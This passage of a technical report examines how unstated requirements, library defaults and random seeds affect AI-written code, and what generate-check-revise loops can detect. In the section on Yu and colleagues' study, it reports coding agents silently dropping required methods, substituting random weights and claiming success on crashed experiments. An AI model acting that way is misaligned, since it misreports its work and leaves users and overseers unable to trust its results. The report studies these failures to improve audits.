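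The split between stages also depends heavily on the agent. Codex and Claude Code, both running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same issues, resolved nearly the same share of tasks, 40.5% and 39.3%. But requirement failures made up 26.4% of the runs with Codex and 40.5% of those with Claude Code. The two agents may really fail in different ways, or one may leave a fuller record of its reasoning for the judge to read.

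### Removing detail from the same task

It is easier to tell how much wrong behaviour missing detail causes if only the text of the request changes. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) started with 718 requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the bug or the wanted feature, sometimes with a little extra such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used benchmarks of changes to existing software. Kim and colleagues then shortened 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real requests and rewrote them in a casual style, but kept the hidden tests the same.

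In this August 2026 study, seven models resolved 46.8% of the tasks on average with the original texts and 40.4% with the short ones. Every model did worse, by between 4.0 and 8.0 percentage points. The average drop was about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 for new features. Further comparisons showed that the casual style made little difference, and that some kinds of detail were worth far more than others:

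- For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 points.
- For new features, stating the reason for the request raised it by up to 7.
- Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's system had no measurable benefit.

Kim and colleagues report that only 5% of real requests contain the two useful kinds of information.

With the short texts, the models failed about 60 of every 100 tasks, and the longer original texts would have prevented about six of those failures. This seems far less than the share that Zhou and colleagues attribute to requirements, but the original texts are ordinary issues with gaps of their own. Kim and colleagues measured only the value of detail that people had written down, so their figure leaves out the failures that Zhou and colleagues were counting, which came from detail that was never written.

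In both studies the agents could also consult existing code, which supplies many details that the text omits. Programs written from a specification alone seem to depend more on how detailed it is. *The Specification Gap* (March 2026), a study of 51 tasks, found that the share of tests passed fell by about 33 percentage points as the experimenters reduced the specification's structural detail across four levels. The drop was similar whether a single agent wrote the program or several agents wrote separate parts.

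In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed product requirements document (PRD) for each of 480 open-source projects, then made three vaguer versions by hiding interface details, edge cases and design constraints. They kept the tests the same, so any difference in results comes from the information the agent had. The six models they evaluated in July 2026 did much better with the full PRD. Letting the models question a simulated user about the vaguer versions made up only part of the difference.

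Learning what the client wants doesn't ensure a working program, either. Some benchmarks, such as ClarifyCodeBench and SWE-Clar, let models ask questions before they write code. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. After questioning a simulated client, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on an exam about the client's requirements. Its code passed all the acceptance tests on 67 of the 100 tasks, the best result of the nine models tested.

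### When vaguer prompts work better

Akli and colleagues provide the main evidence that extra detail can do harm. Their April 2026 study tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on prompts altered in three ways. On LiveCodeBench, the altered prompts fixed about as many programs as they broke. Removing one constraint lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Replacing precise words with vaguer ones lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points respectively, and typing errors and messy formatting lowered it by 1.5 and 0.4.

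To find improvements that weren't just luck, Akli and colleagues looked for LiveCodeBench problems on which at least two models went from failing to passing and none went the other way. They found 33 with vaguer wording and 14 with a constraint removed. They describe their root-cause analysis as covering these 47 problems, but its two tables instead classify 52 improvements by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, with vaguer wording and 54 by Claude Sonnet 4 with a constraint removed. Those counts equal the total number of improvements each model made under that alteration, so many of the cases may have occurred in only one model.

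For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two most common explanations, with 14 cases each, were that renaming a variable stopped the model from recalling a wrong solution and that a general term led it to a better method than a specialised term did. In one problem, each country can exchange its currency for the next country's, and the goal is to end up with as much of the last currency as possible. The model's original program worked backwards from the last country and found 3 units instead of 5. When the prompt used the words "entities" and "resources", the program worked forwards and found 5. Akli and colleagues suggest that the word "currency" had led the model to associate the task with converting money in reverse.

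The explanations for Claude Sonnet 4 are different:

| How the removed constraint had misled the model | Cases |
|---|---|
| It suggested the wrong way to read the input | 21 |
| It suggested the wrong algorithm | 19 |
| It led to a faster method that contained a bug | 9 |
| Other, or no clear cause | 5 |

In the largest group, the model's algorithm was already correct with the fuller prompt. None of these explanations involves the fuller text wrongly ruling out a reading. The intended behaviour stayed the same, and the vaguer prompts made the model more likely to implement it correctly. In this report's terms, they removed bugs, so the result is little reassurance to someone whose PRD leaves the intended behaviour open.

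Chance could also account for many of the improvements. When the problem descriptions were worded more vaguely, the ten models went from failing to passing 411 times on 1,055 problems. If those improvements were spread at random, about 58 problems would have improved for two or more models. Akli and colleagues counted 69, before excluding those on which another model got worse. When a constraint was removed, chance would produce about 31 such problems, and they counted 27. Chance would probably produce more than these estimates, because changes cluster on problems that a model can almost solve.

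Akli and colleagues call the study exploratory and say controlled experiments would be needed to confirm the causes. Individual explanations may well be right, but nobody could have known beforehand which constraint to delete. When a constraint was missing, Claude Sonnet 4 went from failing to passing on 54 problems and from passing to failing on 69.

### When the test is at fault

A program can fail a hidden test without doing anything wrong if the test depends on a choice that the requirement left open. This problem is common in older benchmarks. SpecFix, a tool for repairing ambiguous descriptions, found ambiguity worth repairing in 43.58% of the benchmark descriptions it examined. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites two audits of the benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing, and found serious faults in the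 tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The rate for the whole benchmark may be lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that looked suspicious. DeepSWE's audit of 789 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks found that the tests had rejected a reasonable solution in 24.0% of cases.

E2E-SWE, a benchmark from Meta, has 186 tasks in which an agent builds a whole project from a written specification. A project has to pass every test, so a single unfair one can ruin an otherwise correct attempt. Ding and colleagues try to prevent this as follows:

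1. A software engineer, helped by a language model, writes new tests that check only what a user of the program could observe. The engineer writes the specification afterwards, so that it covers everything in the tests.
2. A reviewing model compares the tests with the original project, without seeing the specification, and flags tests that depend on how that project happens to work inside.
3. A second reviewing model, in a check called Spec Fairness, compares the tests with the specification, without seeing the original project. It flags any test that depends on a choice the specification leaves open, unless a standard convention in the field settles it.
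4. Coding agents attempt the task. For each failed test, a reviewing model decides whether the program broke a stated requirement or the test was unfair.
5. Another model corrects the specification or the tests, and the process repeats.

When a choice the specification leaves open turns up in this way, the authors can either add the missing rule or loosen the test to accept any reasonable option.

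Ding and colleagues audited one attempt at every task by each of four models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In 29 of the 744 attempts (3.9%), the judge attributed at least one failed test to the task. Ignoring those tests would have turned 16 failed attempts (2.2% of all attempts) into passes. The four models fail about half of their attempts on average, so unfair tests accounted for roughly 4% of failures.

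The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the models under test. It followed the procedure that Ding and colleagues had used to repair the tasks, so it may have missed the same faults that the repair missed. Ding and colleagues also warn that the judge could make the opposite error, by overlooking a requirement spread across several parts of the specification and wrongly blaming the task.

Pass@1 on E2E-SWE ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. On NL2Repo-Bench, an earlier benchmark of the same type that uses the original projects' own tests, 11 of the same 13 models scored close to 10%. Ding and colleagues suspect that unstated requirements and overly strict tests make many NL2Repo-Bench tasks impossible, although the two benchmarks' tasks also differ in other ways. Claude Opus 5 failed almost a third of the E2E-SWE tasks, and if the audit is roughly right, missing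 detail explains few of those failures.

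## What happens when initial values and random draws are left unstated?

The example PRD describes a small neural network trained on randomly compressed data. The required output is an average accuracy that nobody knows beforehand, so hidden tests can't contain the right answer. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the unstated choices can matter.

### The starting weights

A programmer who doesn't mention the initial weights gets whatever the software library does by default. PyTorch and Keras, two widely used libraries for neural networks, have different defaults. Both build networks from linear layers, which Keras calls dense layers. Such a layer takes *n* numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and computes each of its outputs as

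*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*,

where each *w* is a weight and *b*, the bias, is another adjustable number.

According to PyTorch's *Linear* page, the library draws each weight uniformly from −1/√*n* to 1/√*n* for a layer with *n* inputs. Keras' *Dense layer* page lists "Glorot uniform" as the default. Keras' *Layer weight initializers* page gives the range for this default as −*L* to *L*, where *L* = √(6/(*n* + *m*)) and *m* is the number of outputs.

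A uniform draw between −*L* and *L* has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of *L*²/3. PyTorch's weights therefore have a variance of 1/(3*n*). Keras's weights have a variance of 2/(*n* + *m*), which is 1/*n* for a layer with as many outputs as inputs.

Suppose the inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and ignore the biases. Each of the *n* terms in the sum adds the variance of one weight, so the output has a variance of 1/3 in PyTorch and 1 in Keras. Each later layer multiplies the variance by the same factor, so after four square layers it is (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 in PyTorch and still 1 in Keras. A typical output is therefore nine times smaller in PyTorch.

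Most networks also apply a simple function between layers, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so halves the average square of the signal. With a ReLU after each of the four layers, the average square falls to 1/1,296 in PyTorch and 1/16 in Keras, so the ratio is still 81. Biases make a small difference, because Keras starts them at zero while PyTorch draws them from the same range as the weights. With 100 inputs per layer and no ReLU, PyTorch's biases raise the final variance from 0.012 to 0.017. But a bias adds the same amount for every data point, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

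Training changes the weights, so a weaker signal at the start doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy at the end. The weaker signal matters more if training is short, because the corrections that training passes back through the layers shrink in the same way. In the example without ReLU, corrections to the first layer pass through three later ones, so in PyTorch they start out √27 ≈ 5 times smaller. The PRD also doesn't specify the length of training, which determines whether leaving the initial values unstated is harmless.

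A network with one layer learns normally when all its weights start at zero. With two or more linear layers and biases that also start at zero, no signal passes forward or backward, and training can change only the last layer's biases. The program then gives the same answer for every data point. If the test set has ten equally common classes, every run reports an accuracy of 10%, without an error message.

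Naming a method in the PRD may not settle which initial values to use. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear* sets the default weights with `kaiming_uniform_`, named after the researcher Kaiming He. Keras has a "He uniform" method, also named after him, with a variance of 2/*n*. PyTorch's function has an extra setting, *a*, which makes the variance 2/((1 + *a*²)*n*). The linear layer sets *a* to √5, so the variance is 1/(3*n*), one-sixth of the Keras value. A PRD that asks for "Kaiming initialisation, as in PyTorch" can therefore be read in at least two ways.

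### One projection or ten

The random projection *R* raises a different problem. Moving one step of the program changes what the average means:

```python
# one projection for all ten runs
R = draw_projection()
scores = [train_and_test(R) for run in range(10)]

# a new projection for every run
scores = [train_and_test(draw_projection()) for run in range(10)]
```

Assume that *R* stays frozen during training, and write the accuracy in run *i* as

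*a*ᵢ = μ + *p* + *e*ᵢ.

Here μ is the average accuracy over all the projections the program could draw, *p* is the luck of the projection it did draw, and *e*ᵢ is the luck of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose *p* has a variance of 4 and *e*ᵢ a variance of 1, so that they typically shift the accuracy by two percentage points and one point respectively. (These figures are invented, like the PRD.)

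If every run has its own projection, averaging reduces both kinds of luck. The average of ten runs has a variance of (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5, so its standard error, the typical distance from μ, is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 points.

If all ten runs share a projection, they also share *p*, and averaging reduces only the training noise. A program that estimates the standard error from the spread of its ten results would report √(1/10) ≈ 0.32. The true uncertainty about μ is √(4 + 1/10) ≈ 2.02, more than six times as large. If the program resets the seed before every run, all ten results are normally identical:

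| How the program draws *R* | Standard error reported | True uncertainty about μ |
|---|---|---|
| New projection for every run | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One projection for all runs | 0.32 | 2.02 |
| Seed reset before every run | 0 | 2.24 |

The version with the smallest reported error estimates μ least reliably. Adding runs on one projection widens the gap between the reported error and the true uncertainty. With 1,000 runs, the reported error falls to 0.03, while the true uncertainty stays at 2.00. Even with ten runs, the usual 95% range around the average would contain μ only about a quarter of the time.

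All three versions run without error. They have the same expected average, μ, so no one can tell from a single printed percentage which version produced it. The program that redraws *R* would almost always pass a hidden test that accepted any average within three points of μ, but the one with a shared *R* would also pass about 86% of the time.

Sharing a projection is appropriate if the author plans to build that particular projection into a product. In that case, they want to estimate μ + *p*, and 0.32 is the right standard error. Sharing also helps when comparing two training methods, provided that a lucky projection helps both equally. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.45, because *p* cancels out, compared with √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 if every run of both methods used a new projection. The PRD's stated goal, to find out how much a network can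 learn from "randomly compressed data", seems to favour the average over many projections, but it doesn't rule out the other reading. Mitsui's decision pins are meant to settle this kind of choice in advance.

Training *R* along with the weights could correct an unlucky draw, so the accuracy would probably rise and the variance of 4 would probably fall. But the results would then describe an ordinary network with an extra layer, rather than one that learns from random compression.

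### Defaults for randomness

Defaults also differ between libraries. scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, includes a random projection. According to the *sklearn.random projection.GaussianRandomProjection* page, it draws the matrix when the program calls `fit`, with no fixed seed unless the programmer sets one. The program therefore gets ten projections if it calls `fit` inside the loop, but only one if it calls `fit` once before the loop. If the programmer passes a whole number as the seed, perhaps to make the results repeatable, every call produces the same matrix.

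VeRA, a method for adapting large models, depends on the opposite choice. According to Hugging Face's *VeRA* page, all the adapted layers share the same frozen random matrices, and training changes only small sets of numbers for each layer. A program can leave the matrices out of the saved file and regenerate them from a fixed seed. A coding model trained on both kinds of program has examples to support either interpretation.

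scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* gives different advice for different kinds of randomness. It concerns cross-validation, in which a program repeatedly splits the data into a training part and a test part. For randomness inside the learning method, scikit-learn recommends a new draw each time, because a good score with one seed may be luck. For the splits, it usually recommends a fixed seed, so that competing methods face the same data. A PRD that only says "set a random seed" doesn't distinguish between them.

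Leaving a seed unset doesn't guarantee new draws. According to Keras, an initialiser, the object that supplies starting weights, returns the same values each time a program calls it, even without a seed. A program that creates one initialiser and calls it in all ten runs would start every run from the same weights, although nothing in the code appears to fix them.

### Missing seeds in published simulations

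These problems existed before language models wrote code. In *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the results of eight published health models from the original code. A discrete-event simulation follows a system from one event to the next, such as patients arriving, waiting for a bed and leaving, and draws many of the times at random. The researchers allowed up to 40 hours of work per model and fully reproduced four of the eight. For the other four, they reproduced between 12.5% and 94.1% of the results they had selected, after 18 to 28 hours each.

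Three of the models had no random seed. When the new results differed from the published ones, Heather and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was random variation or a fault in the code. In this report's terms, the missing seed is an unstated choice that may not damage the result but hides other faults.

In half of the studies, the code used different parameter values from those stated in the article, which often changed the results considerably. These mismatches are departures from stated requirements. Heather and colleagues included correct parameters among the five recommendations that would have helped their reproductions most, but they didn't include setting a seed. Missing code for alternative scenarios was another major obstacle, partly because the articles described many of the scenarios ambiguously.

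In *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research*, Monks, Harper and Heather (2025) used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to write code for two health simulations based on the text of the articles that described them. One was a critical care model from 2010 and the other a stroke model from 2016. Both programs worked, but only one matched the published results. The researchers think the other probably didn't match because its article left out information about distributions, which describe how random quantities such as the length of a hospital stay vary.

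A simple queue illustrates how much a missing distribution can matter. Suppose patients arrive at random for a single bed, stay for an average of *s* = 5 days and occupy the bed ρ = 80% of the time. A standard formula gives the average wait as

*W* = *s* × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2,

where *c* is the standard deviation of the stay divided by its mean. If every patient stays exactly five days, *c* is 0 and the average wait is 10 days. If the stays follow an exponential distribution, a common choice in such models, *c* is 1 and the wait is 20 days. An article that gives only the average stay allows both.

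### One overlooked instruction

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, tested how much such details matter when the simulated people are language models. They rebuilt a naming game from a 2025 article in *Science Advances*. In the game, 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and each chooses M or Q. They gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't. Eventually the whole group tends to settle on one letter.

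Downes and colleagues identified six choices that someone rebuilding the game has to make. They built a baseline version, changed one choice at a time, and ran each version 20 times. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't one of the original models.

| Change from the baseline | Where the original settles the choice | Share of runs settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.35 |
| Memory written as a story | Supplement | 0.45 |
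| Memory written as structured data | Supplement | 0.30 |
| Oldest memories first | Supplement | 0.45 |
| Score counted over the whole game | Supplement | 0.35 |
| Everyone paired in each round | Supplement | 0.55 |
| Model answers as a player, not an observer | Main text | 1.00 |
| Unreadable answer replaced at random, without a retry | Nowhere | 0.35 |

Only one change had a clear effect. The original article tells the model to act as an outside observer who predicts what a player will do. When Downes and colleagues instead addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, in about 5 rounds on average compared with 16 in the baseline. Someone building "a naming game" could easily write the prompt that way. But because the article includes the observer instruction, doing so would miss a stated requirement rather than fill in an unstated one.

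The original leaves only one choice completely open, which is how to handle an unreadable answer. That choice made no difference, since fewer than 1% of calls returned such an answer.

The other changes may have had effects too small to detect. With 20 runs each, shares of 0.35 and 0.55 are about 1.3 standard errors apart, and detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 95 runs per version. The researchers also used a temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) of 0.7 instead of the original 0.5. Downes and colleagues note that the original value is in the supplement and easy to miss.

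A wording choice left open can greatly affect the result with one model and barely affect it with another. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2026) that gave agents the same personal details as prose, a list or a table. The format alone changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points, but by only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.

Downes and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ODD+LLM. It extends ODD, a standard template for describing simulations of interacting agents, with sections for the language model and its settings, the exact prompts and the handling of failed answers. They checked 28 published simulations for this information. Of the 306 scores they gave for how prompts are built and answers are processed, 77% marked a detail as missing or incomplete, and no article fully described its main call to the model. One person did all the scoring,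 and the 77% doesn't measure how much the gaps affected results. They counted 21 such gaps in the naming game itself but tested only six choices.

### When an agent changes the experiment

The strongest evidence on code written by AI agents comes from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*. In August 2026, they reported on ABE-Ralph, a system that uses Claude to reproduce published machine-learning experiments and then audits the result. Before any coding, it puts the paper's requirements in a contract, a structured text file with three kinds of constraint:

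- Structural constraints list the components the code must contain, such as particular layers.
- Procedural constraints cover the data, the training and the settings.
- Evaluative constraints name the measures of success, the methods to compare and the expected result.

The contract limits how the agent may deal with problems. If the computer runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64. After a run, three checks compare the work with the contract. The first covers the numbers. If *m* is the new method's score, *m*₀ the score of the method it should beat, and an asterisk marks the paper's own figures, the check requires

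sign(*m* − *m*₀) = sign(*m*\* − *m*₀\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted error. The second check has a model judge whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, and the third searches the code for the required components. A reproduction has to pass all three. The agent can also revise its work in a loop, as in RePro, another system for turning papers into code.

Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions, each of a different method. They found no silent departures in 13 runs and a total of 33 in the other 17:

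| Silent departure | Runs | Example | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | A language model trained on tasks the agent chose, not the paper's | Stated requirement missed |
| Procedure changed | 6 | An image classifier trained from scratch, not from pretrained weights | Stated requirement missed |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | A shallower network beat the full one when data was limited | Can follow from an open choice of scale |
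| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 | "acc" where the checker expected "accuracy" | Mismatch with the checker |
| Experiment unfinished | 16 | One of three required configurations tested | Stated requirement missed |

Yu and colleagues define a departure as a violation of constraints set beforehand, so most of these departures are not unstated choices. The main exception is the reversed conclusions. A contract that permits a smaller experiment may leave open how much smaller, and the paper's method may need a large one to show its advantage. But three of the four reversals occurred in runs where part of the method was also missing or changed.

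One of those runs concerned PEGASUS, a model that summarises text. The paper starts from pretrained weights, but when the download failed, the agent started from random ones, which broke a stated constraint. After training on 50,000 examples, PEGASUS scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, two models it should have beaten. If the paper had not mentioned the starting weights, the same code would have silently resolved an open choice. The result would have been just as misleading, but comparing the code with the paper would not have revealed the problem.

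In another run, on a reinforcement learning method, all nine attempts at the required continuous-control tasks crashed. A missing detail in the requirements can't explain why the report still claimed success on such tasks, based on a simpler task that only requires choosing among discrete actions.

Limited computing power probably caused many of the departures. The published example of a contract allows at most 18 hours on a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory, and 16 of the 17 affected runs were unfinished. The count could be too low, because the published pseudocode for the checks is less thorough than their description. The first check looks for the expected names in the results file without comparing any scores, and the second relies on the agent's own report of the experiment.

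Yu and colleagues also removed the instructions for each check in turn. From 44.2, the average score fell by 5.5 points without the model's review of the evidence, by 1.6 without the code check and by 0.7 without the check on numbers. The small effect of the check on numbers fits the PEGASUS case only loosely, since the numbers there were plainly wrong. It fits the random projection case better, since a program there can print a plausible average even if it solves a different problem.

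Giving an agent the constraints didn't ensure that it followed them. Claude Code received instructions equivalent to the contract, but it often removed parts of a network or reduced image resolution to get a program to finish. It scored 78 out of 100 for alignment with the original method, compared with 90 for ABE-Ralph.

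## What can a generate-check-revise loop detect?

ABE-Ralph's agent can revise its work after an audit, which makes it one example of a generate-check-revise loop. The general procedure is short:

```python
code = write(requirement)                          # draft
for attempt in range(max_rounds):
    report = check(code, requirement, evidence)    # check
    if report.no_problems:                         # stopping rule
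        break
    code = revise(requirement, code, report)       # feedback and revision
```

Here `evidence` stands for anything the check uses besides the code and the requirement, such as tests from the user, and it is often empty. The loop stops when the check finds no problems or when it reaches the round limit. A clean report means only that the check found no problems, so the loop's value depends on what the check can detect.

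*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the generate-criticise-revise pattern to two 2023 systems, Self-Refine and Reflexion. Self-Debug, from the same year, applied the idea to programming and added the results of running the code. According to the survey, almost all newer systems also base their criticism on something outside the model, such as running the program or searching a database.

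### A website regenerated four times

*Frontend Diffusion* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates a website and then revises it in a loop. The user sketches a web page and describes it in a few sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, turns the sketch and description into a product requirements document (PRD), and the PRD into a website. The model then suggests three to five improvements, and the system adds these to the user's description and generates the site again from the same PRD. By default it does this four times, whatever the suggestions are.

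The request for improvements includes the previous version's code, but not the PRD or the user's description. It covers colours, typography, layout and similar matters. If the PRD requires a list of publications and the code lacks one, this check would not reveal the omission. The next version might include the list anyway, because the model receives the PRD again when it rewrites the code.

Comparing the code with the PRD would catch a missing list, but not a colour scheme the user dislikes. The model also wrote the PRD, so the document may already contain choices the user never made. Ding, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 13 master's and doctoral students who had tried the tool. One student, who said the tool had assumed orange, yellow and green for Indian vegetarian food, wanted to see some colour options first. Another thought it should ask follow-up questions. A third liked a music player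 that stayed in view during scrolling, which the request hadn't mentioned.

The interviews don't show whether the last version of a site was closer than the first to what the user wanted. Users could look through all the versions and pick one. After the sketch and description, this choice is the only step that adds information about what they want.

### Where each check gets its information

Checks differ in how reliable they are and in where their information comes from. For unstated choices, the source matters more:

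| Check | Source of its information | What it can show about an unstated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling or running the code | The rules of the programming language | Nothing, if every reading runs |
| Tests supplied with the task | Whoever wrote the tests | Whether the code matches that person's choice on the inputs tested |
| Tests the model wrote | The requirement or the code, plus the model's training | Whether the code matches the model's guess |
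| Self-review | The requirement and the code, plus the model's training | That a choice is open, but not which option the user wants |
| Frozen specification | Whoever wrote the specification | Whether the code matches the option written there |
| A person | What that person wants | Which option is right, if the person notices the choice |

Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability, from formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, down to a model's assessment of its own work. They find that reported improvements tend to follow the same order, and summarise the evidence on revising outputs as "no external signal, no reliable improvement". But a reliable check can still lack necessary information. For example, a formal verifier can prove that a program follows its specification even if the specification includes a choice the user would have rejected.

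The same type of check can also fall into different categories, depending on who supplied its contents. A frozen specification that a person wrote or approved can record that person's decisions. If a model wrote the specification from the PRD and nobody read it, it records the model's guesses, and checking the code against it makes those guesses harder to change.

### When two readings fit the text

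Suppose a requirement has two valid readings, *P* and *Q*, and a check uses only the requirement and the code. If the check rejects only programs that contradict the requirement, it accepts programs that implement either reading. If it rejects a program that implements *Q*, the rejection must come from the model's expectations about what people usually mean. The check would then reject that program just as readily for a user who wanted *Q*.

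This puts a limit on what any number of rounds can achieve. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of people who want reading *i* among all those who would write *d*, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the loop ends with a program for reading *i*. Everyone submits the same text, so *q*ᵢ is the same whoever is asking. The probability that the program matches the user's intention is therefore

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … ≤ max *p*ᵢ.

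The left side is an average of the *p*ᵢ, weighted by the *q*ᵢ, and an average can't exceed its largest member.

For example, suppose that 70% of users want reading A and 30% want B, and that the model also produces A 70% of the time. One sample matches the intention with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A loop that always settles on A matches it 70% of the time, and no loop that works from the text alone can do better. Taking the majority among three independent samples gives a result in between. If the model's preference is the reverse of the users', the same procedures make matters worse:

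| Procedure, with a model that favours A 70 to 30 | 70% of users want A | 30% of users want A |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 58% | 42% |
| Majority of three samples | 61% | 39% |
| Always A | 70% | 30% |

These figures are averages over users. In the first column, a person who wants B gets it from a single sample 30% of the time, but never from a loop that always settles on A. More rounds help the majority but hurt this person, and both see the same clean report at the end.

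A real loop needn't move towards the likelier reading. Suppose the model writes one set of tests from the requirement, the tests encode reading A with probability 70%, and the model revises its code until it passes. The code and the tests disagree at first in 42% of cases, so the model often has to revise the code. But the final program follows the tests, which are also a single guess, so the probability that it matches the intended reading is still 58%.

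Some evidence from outside programming fits this account. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Revision moved the text towards what the revising model would have written itself, and did less to correct errors in the draft.

### The same limit in information theory

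The argument is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If MI stands for mutual information and *P*\* for the intended program, then

MI(*P*\*; output) ≤ MI(*P*\*; *d*).

Processing the text can lose information about the user's intention but can't add any (the data processing inequality). In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) uses this inequality to derive a ceiling on reliability for each task that holds for models of any size. In the example with 70% and 30%, the text leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about what the user wants (a fair coin toss has 1 bit), and this uncertainty is the same in the last round of a loop as in the first.

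The inequality limits information, but accuracy can still rise while information stays the same, as when a loop goes from 58% to 70%. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a similar distinction. More computation can give better access to the information already in the inputs, but can't add to it.

This explains why loops can be useful for bugs and missed requirements. If a PRD asks for ten runs and the program does five, the PRD contains everything needed to find the fault, so a second look may catch it. The example PRD's stated goal, to find out how much a small network can learn, also helps with some choices that its requirements leave open. If all the initial weights are zero and the program reports 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, a reviewer has good reason to suspect that the network isn't learning. But if all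 ten runs share one random projection, the program prints a plausible average, and the PRD doesn't show whether its author would object.

### Information from outside the text

The limit no longer applies once the loop receives information that depends on what this particular user wants. Majumdar proves that extra context raises the limit whenever it carries information about the target that the input doesn't. The paper lists "code with ambiguous specs" among the tasks where clarification can in principle close the whole gap. It contrasts these tasks with creative writing, where part of the gap remains because no single answer is right.

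Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty in a similar way. With H for the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and *c* for the context, their formula becomes

H(*P*\* given *d*) = H(*P*\* given *d* and *c*) + MI(*P*\*; *c* given *d*).

The first term on the right is what stays unclear even in context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. Cheng and Cotterell use an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to mean that somebody should bring one. The other workers understand because they are on the building site too. Cheng and Cotterell's limit applies to anything that receives only the words, including a model that has learned perfectly from unlimited text.

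In programming, the missing context can come from several places:

- **Worked examples.** In the contest problem described earlier, a sample answer of 18 made up for the missing words "distinct positive".
- **The user's data.** A request to read the dates in a file doesn't say whether 03/04/2026 is in March or April. If the file also contains 25/12/2026, a program that expects the month first will crash. Running the code then reveals an unstated choice, because the file came from the user.
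- **Existing code.** Suppose that nine out of ten users already have code that follows the convention they want, whichever it is. A model that copies the existing convention will then match the intention 90% of the time, compared with the 70% available from the text alone.

Context can also mislead a model, because it helps only to the extent that it matches what the user wants, and the model may follow it even when it doesn't. In Zhu and colleagues' to-do list experiment, moving two examples from one file to another completely changed gpt-6-sol's choice, though few users would think the location of old code expresses what they want.

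### Open choices in tests and reviews

If the argument is right, tests that a model writes from a requirement shouldn't reliably settle what the requirement leaves open. Mitsui's October 2026 experiment, described earlier, supports this. Each task left one choice open, and 42.7% of the model-written test sets failed to distinguish between two programs that made that choice differently. The figure ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models.

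One of the tasks asks for the volume of a sphere and doesn't say what to do with a negative radius. With a radius of −2, one program raises an error and the other returns −33.51. With a radius of 3.5, every reading of the task gives the same result, so a loop that tests only positive radii would accept either program.

The other 57.3% of the sets contain at least one test that separates the two programs, but such a test doesn't necessarily detect a mistake. A test that expects an error for a radius of −2 assumes one of the two behaviors is correct, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer it. If the user wanted −33.51, the loop would replace a correct program with a wrong one and then report that every test passes.

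Mitsui also gave a model the requirement, the tests and the finished program for ten of the tasks, and asked where the program might depart from what was intended. In 30 reviews (three per task), the model named the choice the requirement left open only 4 times. When asked to review the requirement instead, it named that choice in all 30.

The second result is consistent with the argument about information. A careful reader can tell from the text alone that a requirement has two possible readings, without knowing which one its author wants. A loop can therefore detect that a requirement is ambiguous, but not that the program follows the wrong reading. Looking at a finished program seems to make the ambiguity harder to notice, perhaps because a working answer draws attention away from the alternatives.

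The list of open points still has to go to somebody who can settle them. The reviews of the requirement listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the choice that Mitsui had deliberately left open. The rest may also have been real gaps, since even a short requirement leaves many things unsettled. But the reviews don't show which points matter to the user, so a model that revises its code to address all seven is guessing again. Mitsui proposes a "decision pin", in which a person chooses between two results before the model writes the program.

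The perfect score should also be read with some caution, because it comes from ten small functions and Claude Sonnet 5 drafted the benchmark's open choices. A model can therefore recognise these choices, so they may be easier to find than the ones that cause trouble in a real PRD.

### Tests written from the code

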